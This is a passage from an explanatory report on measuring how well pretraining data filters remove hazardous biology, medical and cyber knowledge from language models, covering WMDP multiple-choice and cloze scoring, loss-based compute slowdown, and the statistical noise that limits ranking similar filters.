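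Their unfiltered model still knew less than other open-weight models of about its size. On the same questions, OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4%. Even the smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 61.0%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the gap to the other models' much longer training and more careful tuning. Their experiment therefore shows how filtering affects a model with moderate knowledge of the subject. Filtering may work better or worse on a model that would otherwise answer nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly.

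Chen and colleagues had much less room to measure their filter's effect. Their unfiltered model scored 33.7%, so even a perfect filter could have lowered the score by only 8.7 points. The questions that such a weak model gets right are probably about widely repeated facts, which are the hardest to remove completely. Their filter might do better on the rarer facts that a stronger model would learn, but they couldn't have detected this with a model this weak.

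Rathi and Radford had the same problem in medicine. In early experiments, even their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did poorly on the relevant tests when trained on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages. They switched to its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, to give the unfiltered models enough biomedical text. Unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were still too weak for multiple-choice exams to show whether filtering had worked.

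### Could the filtered model just be bad at multiple choice?

A model may also score badly because it has had little practice with the format. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on about 122,000 questions, mostly from school reading-comprehension tests, accuracy on similar held-out questions rose from 23% to 66%.

A biology filter could well distort the comparison by making only the filtered model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. Exams and worksheets contain many technical terms, so a blocklist may remove many of the pages from which a model would have learned the format. The filtered model would then do worse on WMDP partly because it was unfamiliar with the format.

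O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by giving two finished models, the unfiltered one and the weak-filter one, the same extra training on multiple-choice questions. They took 98,764 multiple-choice documents, about 36 million tokens, from the training material published with MMLU, and ran the blocklist over them so that the extra training would not teach the missing biology. They then tested both models again on the 868 harder-to-guess WMDP biology questions.

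| Model | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | +2.07 |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% | +1.96 |

The filtered and unfiltered models both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten. If lack of practice with the format had been holding back the filtered model, it should have gained more than the unfiltered one. Both models' MMLU scores fell by two to three points, which also suggests that they had already learned the format. O'Brien and colleagues attribute that learning to the annealing data, which included 8.4 billion tokens of question-and-answer material from the Flan collection.

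This is good evidence that the weak-filter model's low score reflects missing knowledge. They did not run the check on the strong-filter model, which lost nearly twice as many annealing documents. That model probably had enough practice too, since most of Flan would have passed either filter.

### Measuring small models by their loss

Small models take little enough compute to train that researchers can use many of them to compare filters, but they can't pass the exams. Rathi and Radford instead measured how well each model predicts text on the subject. They took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaged these values over the whole text. This average is the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in two, its loss is about 0.7, and if it gives one in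 twenty, its loss is about 3.

Loss improves measurably even in models that would do no better than guessing on an exam, so it can show small differences that exam scores would miss. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers about other subjects from arXiv and PhilPapers. A good filter raises the loss on the medical articles and leaves the loss on the other texts nearly unchanged.

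But it is hard to know what to make of a loss that is, say, 0.3 higher. Rathi and Radford therefore converted it into the compute slowdown. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each one's medical loss against the compute used to train it, with both axes on logarithmic scales, where the points fall roughly on a straight line. They then took a filtered model and read off the line how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. Dividing the filtered model's own training compute by that amount gives the slowdown. (Their appendix writes the fraction the other way up, so there a smaller number means a stronger filter.)

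Suppose that unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have losses on medical text of 4.00, 3.60, 3.24 and 2.92. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.60. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, or 1% of the compute, so the slowdown is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100.

If the filtered model's loss had been 3.42, which is 5% lower, the matching compute would have been about 31 units and the slowdown about 33. Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a small change in loss greatly changes the slowdown.

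Rathi and Radford's largest models had slowdowns of 7,000 for token removal and 30 for document filtering. On this invented line, those slowdowns would correspond to losses about 50% and 17% higher than the unfiltered model's. The slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200, but that doesn't mean the model trained with token removal knows 200 times less medicine.

The figure of 7,000 also seems to depend on extrapolation. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and increased the amount of training text in step with the size, so the largest took roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A slowdown above 900 means that the filtered model predicted medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered model did, so they would have had to extend the line beyond the models they had trained to find the matching compute. "Thousands" is a safer reading than 7,000.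 The figure for document filtering falls well within the 900-fold range.

Rathi and Radford themselves also object that loss partly measures the filter's own intervention. A model that never practises predicting the word "catheter" will give it a low probability, which raises the loss even if the model has worked out from context what a catheter is. They therefore also tested their largest models with questions. All the filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, so the exams confirm that filtering worked but can't distinguish well between the methods.

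The difference is easier to see in written answers. In one published example, the models were asked how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model trained with document filtering also mentioned food, but gave *Salmonella* and other unrelated germs as the cause. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

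The slowdown can also show whether the two models in a pair could share part of their training. Training one model halfway, copying it, and filtering only the text the copy sees from then on would save a lot of money. Rathi and Radford tried starting the filter at different points in training, using loss masking and models with up to 521 million weights. Starting it 40% through training made filtering about ten times less effective. Sharing early training between the two models would make a filter look much weaker than it is.

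Glarou and Jaggi count how many tokens of fine-tuning on medical text a model needs to reach an unfiltered model's loss. This measures resistance to relearning, not how much knowledge the model lacked at the start.

### Whether the effect grows with the model

Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. As Rathi and Radford increased compute, medical loss fell faster in the unfiltered models than in the filtered ones, so the gap widened. This is probably because larger models can learn more from the medical text in an unfiltered corpus, while a well-filtered corpus contains little of it. Token filtering caused the greater slowdown at every size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites another 2026 study that found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The paper treats it as an open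 question whether the trend holds for models of biological sequences, and tests this by training protein models of several sizes on data filtered to different degrees.

If the trend continues, small experiments underestimate how well a filter would work on a large model. Developers could then test a filter cheaply on a small model and expect at least as good a result at full size.

Rathi and Radford warn that the slowdown from filtering might grow with model size only up to a point and then shrink. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so a sufficiently capable one might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that the filter missed, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. Longer training might have a similar effect, because training on a larger corpus also exposes the model to more of the text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford trained their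 models on about 20 tokens per weight, and O'Brien and colleagues used 80, but developers often train open-weight models on far more.

Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights to settle this. As of October 2026, the largest filtered and unfiltered models publicly compared seem to be the 6.9-billion-weight models trained by O'Brien and colleagues, though Chen and colleagues' "medium" models could be larger. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models at a single size and filtered a different subject, so their results can't show whether the medical trend continues at larger sizes or where it might change direction.

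## What a hazardous-knowledge score is made of

When O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.79% and the strong-filter model scored 39.91%. The drop of 13 percentage points is 24% of the unfiltered model's score and 46% of its lead over guessing. When they asked 1,076 of the same questions without showing the options, the strong-filter model did no better than guessing, so it had lost the whole lead on that test. Anyone comparing two filters has to know which of these figures they are using and what besides hazardous knowledge affected it.

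### Correcting for guessing

The chance-corrected score is the share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing that the filtered model keeps:

(filtered accuracy − 25) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25)

For the strong filter, this is (39.91 − 25) ÷ (52.79 − 25) = 14.91 ÷ 27.79 ≈ 0.54, so the filtered model kept about 54% of the lead.

The formula is based on the simplifying assumption that a model has learned the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4, which is 25% plus three-quarters of *k*. With accuracy in percent, *k* is therefore (accuracy − 25) ÷ 75. Under this assumption, the unfiltered model had learned 37% of the answers and the strong-filter model had learned 20%. Dividing the strong-filter share by the unfiltered share cancels the 75 and gives the formula.

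Chen and colleagues calculated their 33% reduction in the same way, so it can be compared with the 46%. But their unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and dividing by such a small number makes the reduction sensitive to small changes in accuracy. One more point of accuracy in their filtered model would have changed the reduction by 11 percentage points, compared with less than four in the experiment with the strong filter.

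It is also unclear how much a filter would lower a stronger model's score. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives that model a WMDP biology score of 78.1% and three other open-weight models scores between 83.2% and 86.4%. Taking 13 points off a score of 86% would leave 73%, slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores without such a filter. Taking away 46% of the lead over guessing would leave about 58%. Nobody has shown which of these reductions, if either, would apply to a stronger model.

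### Right answers without the question

Models rarely guess at random. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on WMDP biology. This rule requires no knowledge of biology, yet it scores higher than both the strong-filter and the weak-filter model. The right answer is often the longest in multiple-choice tests, probably because question writers add qualifications to make it indisputable and take less care over the wrong ones.

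They then showed three larger open-weight models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 did slightly better without the questions than their unfiltered model did with them. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

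All three models chose correctly on 405 questions. O'Brien and colleagues call these shortcut questions and use the other 868 as a robust subset. Luck explains few of the 405, since three models guessing at random and independently would all be right on only about 20 of the 1,273. But a question stays in the robust subset if even one of the three models missed it, so some guessable questions remain. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 would still get 33.5% of the robust subset right without seeing the questions, and the other two models 29% and 27%. A model that wasn't used to choose the subset might do better.

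A model that chooses correctly without seeing the question may still be using knowledge of the subject. One of the published shortcut questions asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses multiply. The right option is the longest, so a model could pick it by length. It is also the only option that describes the virus copying its RNA from RNA, so a model that knows some virology could infer the question and answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that on three other benchmarks with high options-only scores, the question a model inferred from the options often matched the real one. The paper concludes that high options-only accuracy, taken alone, exaggerates how flawed a test is.

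### Hiding the options

Cloze scoring prevents a model from comparing the options. The tester gives the model only the question, such as "Which part of an animal cell releases most of its usable energy?", and measures the probability the model assigns to "the nucleus" as a continuation. The tester repeats this for "the mitochondrion" and the other two answers, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. With four possible answers, a model without the relevant knowledge should still score about 25%.

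Long answers need a correction because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer with two tokens of probability 0.1 each has a probability of 0.01. An answer with six tokens of probability 0.3 each has a probability below 0.001, even though the model assigned each of its tokens a higher probability. O'Brien and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of the product by the answer's length. In this example, that gives −2.3 for the short answer and −1.2 for the long one, so the long one scores higher.

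Some questions make no sense without their options. A model can't sensibly rate "both A and C" if it hasn't seen A or C, or pick which of several genes would have the worst effect if the genes aren't listed. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find such questions and dropped the 197 it identified. The remaining 1,076 include many of the shortcut questions, so the cloze and robust scores differ in their questions as well as their format.

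Most published WMDP scores still come from the original multiple-choice format. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, shows the model all four options for each of the 408 chemistry questions and takes the most probable letter as its answer.

### One pair of filters, four results

The strong filter used only the blocklist throughout, while the weak filter added a classifier for the annealing data. The last two columns of this table show the published scores after correcting for chance.

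| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Lead lost, strong | Lead lost, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% | 46% | 42% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% | 50% | 34% |
| 868 robust questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% | 47% | 51% |
| 1,076 questions, cloze scoring | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% | all | 84% |

(The strong filter's figures don't quite add up. Its scores on the shortcut and robust questions imply 500 correct answers, while its overall score implies 508. Another table in the same paper gives 42.97% for the unfiltered model and 35.37% for the strong filter on the robust questions, which would make the loss 42%.)

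Scores fell most on the shortcut questions, by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one, compared with about nine on the robust questions. If the models had answered the shortcut questions purely by test-taking tricks, removing biology from their training data should have made little difference. Many of these questions evidently do draw on biology, as the influenza example suggests, so dropping them also loses some information about the filter. Dropping them hardly changes the strong filter's score, which is 46% with them and 47% without, but it does change which filter looks better. The strong filter has the lower score on the full set and the weak filter has the lower score on the robust questions, though both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

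The larger disagreement is between 46% and "all", the shares of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing that the strong filter removed in the two formats. The filter lowered scores by similar amounts: 12.9 percentage points on all questions with the options shown, and 11.9 with cloze scoring, where the model could not see them. The shares differ because the unfiltered model beat guessing by 27.8 points in the first format and only 11.3 in the second. After filtering, a lead of about 15 points remained in the first format and none in the second.

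Those 15 points could have several sources. The filtered model may be using shortcuts such as answer length. It may be ruling out wrong options with general biology, which the filter was meant to leave in place. Or it may recognise a hazardous fact that it couldn't have recalled unaided. Only the last of these is hazardous knowledge. It could matter in practice because a person with several candidate procedures might ask the model which is right. Testing the filtered and unfiltered models on the answer options without the questions would help narrow this down by showing how much of each score remains. O'Brien and colleagues report this test for the three larger models but not for their own.

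Cloze scoring comes closer to measuring what a model can recall, but it misses a good deal. A model may know the right answer and expect different wording, especially when the answer is a full sentence. It may also prefer a wrong answer that is phrased more naturally. The comparison with six models from other developers gives an idea of how much this matters. ("Instruct" marks a version trained to follow instructions.)

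| Model | All questions | Robust subset | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 53.69% | 38.10% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Unfiltered model from the filtering study | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |

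Llama scores 26 points lower without the answer options. If we assume that it either knows an answer or guesses, it knows 63% of the answers with the options and 28% without them. Shortcuts can't explain the whole gap, because Llama still scores 64.63% on the robust subset. Cloze scoring must therefore miss some answers that Llama can at least recognise, and it may do the same with the filtered models.

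The strong filter probably removed more than 46% of the target knowledge, because part of the remaining multiple-choice score comes from general biology knowledge and test-taking skill. A cloze score at chance doesn't show that the filter removed all of the target knowledge. A developer who publishes only one of the two figures leaves out evidence about how much the filter removed.

The seven models rank in the same order on the robust subset as on all questions. *BenchMarker* also found that removing shortcut questions from the benchmarks it examined didn't change how models ranked, although removing badly written questions did. Shortcuts seem to matter little for comparing models that differ widely in knowledge. The format matters more. Gemma 3 4B beats the unfiltered model from the filtering study by eight points on all questions. Under cloze scoring, the two are level and Tulu overtakes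 Llama.

The format also affects how filtering compares with other defences. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering against circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the robust multiple-choice questions, but filtering gave slightly lower scores with cloze scoring. In the conference version of their paper (2026), O'Brien and colleagues use the cloze score for the opening chart and claim chance-level performance only for that format.

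### Scores that move for other reasons

One of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments did not go as planned. They expected that teaching a filtered model false biology would make it do even worse on hazardous questions and make it harder to retrain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the biology forget corpus. The mild version contained errors that a non-expert was not meant to notice. For the drastic version, Claude altered the text radically and added many references to school-level cell biology. The researchers then mixed these documents into the annealing data.

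On multiple-choice questions, the false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material later. But in the other tests, they raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology more often than they lowered them, even though false statements shouldn't teach a model true ones. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit regularities in the test. They also think that rewriting each document separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs. Claude may also have left some true statements in place, particularly in the mild version, where most of a paper could survive the rewriting. If so, part of the rise would reflect real knowledge.

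Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers added a fixed disturbance to the signals inside each model and tuned it until the model did well on 32 held-out questions. The disturbance was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores on other questions, but it didn't raise cloze scores. Thirty-two questions can't supply the facts needed to answer hundreds of others. The researchers suggest that the model had instead picked up general tricks for multiple choice, which would explain why the gain disappeared without the answer options.

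A score can also fall while the knowledge remains in the model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves a model's weights untouched and redirects its internal signals as it runs. On Zephyr-7B, the model that Li and colleagues used for their unlearning experiments, the method lowered the WMDP cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. By the chance-corrected formula, the model lost 92% of its lead over guessing. Anyone with the weights could recover that lead in full by switching the redirection off. A filtered model has no redirection to switch off, which is a good reason to take its low score more seriously.

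In cybersecurity, even the link between the questions and the hazardous text is doubtful. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on an unlearning method, checks whether any long word from each correct answer appears anywhere in the forget corpus for the same subject. It found a match for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. When the researchers read five of the cybersecurity matches, four had only a word in common. For instance, the word "address" linked a question about protecting a program's memory to a document about detecting virtual machines. The researchers estimate that the corpus could teach the answers to perhaps 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions.

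Five questions are too few to support that estimate, and the researchers had an interest in the result, because their own method lowered the cyber score by only three to five points. The individual questions are more persuasive than the percentage. In one, the model must say what a short program of repeated arithmetic prints. No document contains the answer, so the model has to work through the code. A cyber filter could lower the score on such questions by making the model worse at programming, which a developer would count as damage. *SHRED* similarly concludes that, in unlearning, a larger fall in the cyber score may come from wider disruption rather than more thorough forgetting.

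This problem is less likely to affect the biology questions, because Li and colleagues wrote them from papers in the corpus. But a shared word is still weak evidence there, and the researchers did not read any of the biology matches.

### When scores reach chance

A multiple-choice score stops falling at about 25%, the level of guessing, once a model can no longer tell the right answer from the wrong ones. A filter that removes just enough data to bring the model to that point will therefore score about the same as one that removes much more. Scores slightly below 25% don't indicate any further loss of knowledge. The strong filter's cloze score of 24.44%, for example, works out to a loss of 105% of the lead over guessing, but the model can't have lost more than its whole lead.

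Models that score near chance on a test can still differ greatly, as Rathi and Radford's medical filters show. The compute slowdown from token removal was more than 200 times that from document filtering, yet models trained with either method scored near chance on two medical exams, one used for admission to medical training in India and one for licensing doctors in the United States. The token-filtered models did do worse than the document-filtered one on the American exam and on the medical questions in MMLU.

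Cloze scoring, which hides the answer options, didn't solve the problem. When Rathi and Radford repeated the exams this way on models without the extra training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models again scored around chance, with token filtering somewhat ahead. Hiding the options makes a test harder, so weak models fall to chance sooner.

The same thing happened with hazardous biology. Under cloze scoring, all four filter combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried came within two points of chance.

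| Main-stage filter | Annealing filter | Robust subset | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% |

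The weak filter has the best result of the four on the robust questions and the worst with cloze scoring. When the researchers average the two columns, the strong filter comes first at 29.90% and the weak filter second at 30.38%. But the filtered models' scores can still fall somewhat on one of these tests and hardly at all on the other, so a half-point lead in the average is very weak evidence of which corpus contains less hazardous knowledge.

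Both tests discard information because they record only which answer ranked first. Cloze scoring already gives the tester the probability of each correct answer, which can keep falling after accuracy has levelled off at 25%. Testers could publish the average of these probabilities, along with the average for the wrong answers, without any extra testing. The wrong answers are needed because a filtered model may assign lower probability to all biological wording, right or wrong. If the gap between right and wrong answers also closed, that would be better evidence of missing knowledge than a score at chance.

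## Telling a real difference between corpora from noise

Hazardous-knowledge scores can distinguish a filtered corpus from an unfiltered one, but the published scores are too imprecise to rank similar filters. On the robust subset of WMDP biology, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43.20%, the strong-filter model 34.68% and the weak-filter model 33.87%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop of about nine points from filtering, but it could easily explain the 0.81-point gap between the two filters.

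Chance affects these scores in four ways. The questions are a sample of those the benchmark's writers could have asked. The same model can score differently when retested. Two models trained on the same corpus differ because each starts training from different random weights. And a developer who tries many filters and reports the best one tends to pick a filter whose score was partly due to luck.

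### How much depends on the choice of questions

The 868 questions stand in for everything else that someone could ask about the subject, and another 868 equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, calls this variation data noise. Its typical size is the standard error of the score:

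√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions)

The standard error of a 34% score on 868 questions is √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 868) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score lies within two standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions, which gives a range of roughly 31% to 37% for this score.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. O'Brien and colleagues don't give standard errors for these scores, but you can calculate them from the accuracies and the number of questions.

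| Comparison | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter and strong filter | 8.52 points | 2.3 points | 3.7 |
| No filter and weak filter | 9.33 points | 2.3 points | 4.0 |
| Strong filter and weak filter | 0.81 points | 2.3 points | 0.4 |

Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. Each filter differs from no filter by much more than that, but the two filters differ from each other by much less. The formula assumes that each question is an independent draw. If several questions come from the same paper, a model will tend to get them all right or all wrong, and the true standard error will be larger than the formula gives.

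### Comparing models question by question

In another respect, the table is too pessimistic, because both models answered the same questions. If the set happened to be easy, both scores would rise and the difference would hardly change. A paired comparison uses this by counting only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

The published percentages imply that the strong-filter model answered 301 questions correctly and the weak-filter model 294. Suppose only one model was right on 173 questions (20% of the total), the strong-filter model on 90 and the weak-filter model on 83. If the models were equally good, which one got each of these questions right would be like a coin toss. In 173 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √173, or 13. Thirteen questions out of 868 is 1.5 percentage points, so pairing cuts the standard error from 2.3 points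 to 1.5.

The gap of seven questions is still only about half a standard error. For it to reach two standard errors, the models could disagree on at most a dozen questions. If they disagreed on 20% of questions, the test would need about 12,000 questions, nearly ten times as many as the biology part of WMDP.

Separately trained models differ on far more than a dozen questions, even when their data are the same. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten versions of each of five small models. The versions differed only in their random seed, a number that set the starting weights and, in this study, how the documents were mixed into batches. They compared the versions' individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a test with four equally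 popular options, this means that two versions choose different options on more than a third of the questions.

Some of those differences only replace one wrong answer with another, so 20% is a plausible guess for the share of questions that just one model gets right. The largest model in that study had only 410 million weights, and larger models may agree more often. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* also finds that models with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes pairing more useful. O'Brien and colleagues report only total scores, but they have released the models, so outsiders could make the paired comparison.

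### When the same model gets different scores

O'Brien and colleagues report their unfiltered model's score on the robust subset as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% in three different tables, which correspond to 373, 375 and 378 correct answers. The strong-filter model has 307 correct answers in one table and 301 in another. That six-question difference is almost as large as the seven-question gap between the strong and weak filters. In the table where the strong-filter model has 307, the weak-filter model leads by 12.

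The paper doesn't explain the discrepancies. This kind of test involves no random choice, so repeating it under the same conditions should give the same score. The researchers may have used a different prompt, saved copy of the model or version of the testing software. Small rounding differences between computers can also change an answer when two options are almost equally probable, but rounding alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score also differs by almost five points between tables.

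A half-point difference doesn't matter when the filter lowers the score by nine points, but it matters a great deal when two filters are less than a point apart. Comparisons between filters should at least stay within one table, where the conditions were presumably the same.

Scores can vary much more on tests in which the model writes its answers, because the model usually picks each word partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems, 20 times each with different random seeds. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on two competitions with only 30 and 40 questions. Written answers would be closer to real use than WMDP, but researchers who switch to them will need either many questions or several answers to each one.

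### The luck of the training run

A paired comparison can show that two models differ, but not that their corpora caused the difference. Two models trained on the same corpus would also differ, and repeating the pretraining is the only direct way to measure by how much.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, nearly the same size as O'Brien and colleagues' models. They used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order for every model and changed only the starting weights. Their test most similar to the robust subset is ARC-Challenge, which has 1,165 four-option questions on school science. The ten finished models averaged 39.7% on it, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points.

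If the scores of single models vary by 0.87 points, the difference between two models typically varies by √2 times as much, or about 1.2 points. The gap between the strong and weak filters is smaller than 1.2 points, so two models trained on the same filtered corpus could easily differ by as much. The 8.5-point drop from no filter to the strong filter is about seven times the typical 1.2-point variation.

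The figure of 1.2 points comes from a different test and corpus, so it is only a rough guide to WMDP. It may also be too low, because filtering changes which documents share a batch, which Madaan and colleagues kept fixed. van der Wal and colleagues varied both the batches and the starting weights. Most of their 50 runs gave similar accuracy, but two were outliers, and only those two had sudden spikes in their loss during training. A filtered model with similar spikes might score badly on WMDP for reasons unrelated to the filter, though it would probably do badly on harmless tests too.

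The variation between runs and the error in the paired comparison overlap a good deal. If exactly one of two models were right on 18% of the 1,165 questions, and each model were equally likely to be the right one, we would expect a spread of about 1.2 points. That 18% is close to the 20% in the earlier example, so adding the two errors would count much of the same randomness twice. Doubling either error gives between 2.5 and 3 points. With one training run per corpus, a gap of less than about three points on the robust subset is therefore weak evidence that one corpus contains less hazardous knowledge.

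Researchers studying data filtering have mostly relied on single training runs. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks on the finished models, running most types three times and fine-tuning each model four times. Their error bars show how much the attacks varied. They report only one model for each combination of filters, so the error bars don't measure how much a second training run would have changed the result. Chen and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models in pairs, but they don't mention retraining any pair with a new seed.

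Rathi and Radford trained models of many sizes, which partly substitutes for repeating runs with different seeds because each size requires a new training run. Token filtering had a larger effect than document filtering at every size. A lucky seed might explain that result at one size, but it is unlikely to explain it at all of them.

### Four filters in two different orders

The scores for O'Brien and colleagues' four filter combinations are so close that their ranking may mean little. Rank 1 is the lowest score, which counts as the safest.

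| Main-stage filter | Annealing filter | Robust subset, correct out of 868 | Rank | Cloze scoring, correct out of 1,076 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 307 (35.37%) | 3 | 263 (24.44%) | 1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 295 (33.99%) | 1 | 288 (26.77%) | 4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 306 (35.25%) | 2 | 277 (25.74%) | 3 |
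| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 319 (36.75%) | 4 | 271 (25.19%) | 2 |

The two tests rank five of the six possible pairs of the four filters in opposite orders. Two random rankings of four filters would differ on at least five pairs one time in six, so the reversals may be due to chance. They may not need an explanation, such as a filter removing facts a model can recall but leaving those it can only recognise.

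The scores also differ by about as much as chance alone would produce. Suppose the four models have the same underlying accuracy, and exactly one of any two answers correctly on 20% of the questions. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would then typically be about 2.2 points on the robust subset and 2.0 points with cloze scoring. The actual gaps are 2.8 and 2.3 points. The filters may still differ, but gaps of this size are poor evidence that they do.

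Two tests with different formats both indicate that all four filters removed something, and this evidence is much stronger than what either test provides about the filters' order. Even the combination with the highest robust score is 6.2 points below the unfiltered model, which is 2.7 standard errors without any pairing. With cloze scoring, every combination is at least 4.8 standard errors below the unfiltered model.

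### How certain is a 33% reduction?

The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report comes from WMDP scores of 33.7 ± 0.4% without the filter and 30.8 ± 0.4% with it. They don't define the ±0.4.

If the 0.4-point error on each score is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the drop is √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 points. The drop of 2.9 points is then about five standard errors from zero. The percentage reduction is less certain because the unfiltered model's lead over guessing is also uncertain. The filtered model kept 5.8 of the 8.7 points of that lead, or 67%. An error of 0.4 is 6.9% of 5.8 and 4.6% of 8.7, and these combine to √(6.9² + 4.6²) ≈ 8.3%. Since 8.3% of 67 is about 5.5, the reduction is 33% with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so it could reasonably be anything from 22% to 44%.

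The true uncertainty is probably larger than ±0.4 points. On all 3,668 WMDP questions, a score of 33.7% has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of questions alone. If Chen and colleagues used only the biology and chemistry parts, which fit their target better, it would be about 1.2 points. A standard error of 0.4 would require about 14,000 questions. The ±0.4 may instead measure how much the score varied across repeat tests with different worked examples in the prompt. With errors of 0.8 points, the 33% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A paired comparison would reduce this somewhat, but it needs results for each question, which the post doesn't give.

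This uncertainty also affects comparisons between studies. The strong filter's 46% reduction on all the WMDP biology questions has a standard error of between five and six percentage points, calculated in the same way. That reduction is 13 points larger than Chen and colleagues', but the standard error of the difference is about eight points, even if we take the ±0.4 at face value. The two figures therefore don't show that O'Brien and colleagues had the better filter, and the studies also used different models, corpora and test questions.

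### Choosing the best of many thresholds

Chen and colleagues' 33% also belongs to a filter and threshold that they chose from several, so luck may have helped the winner.

Suppose a developer tries ten filters that each really lower accuracy to 30.8%, and measures each result with a standard error of 0.4 points. The lowest of the ten scores will on average be about 30.2%. That 0.6-point difference, which is due to chance, would make the reduction look like 40% instead of 33%. A larger standard error or more filters would exaggerate the result further.

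The effect on Chen and colleagues' figure is probably smaller, since they also wanted to keep harmless abilities and did not simply take the lowest WMDP score. Scores that change steadily across a series of thresholds are also some evidence against luck. But Chen and colleagues' mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which suggests that individual points on their curves can be quite noisy.

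Training one more filtered model at the threshold already chosen, and one more unfiltered model, both with new seeds, would have given scores free of the selection effect. A fresh set of questions would also have helped, but it would not have shown whether the chosen model's score came from a lucky training run.

O'Brien and colleagues reduced the risk of this problem by doing little tuning, to avoid fitting the filter to the test. But their main results feature the two of four combinations with the lowest average scores, so selection could have made those two look slightly better than they are.

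### What a more reliable ranking would take

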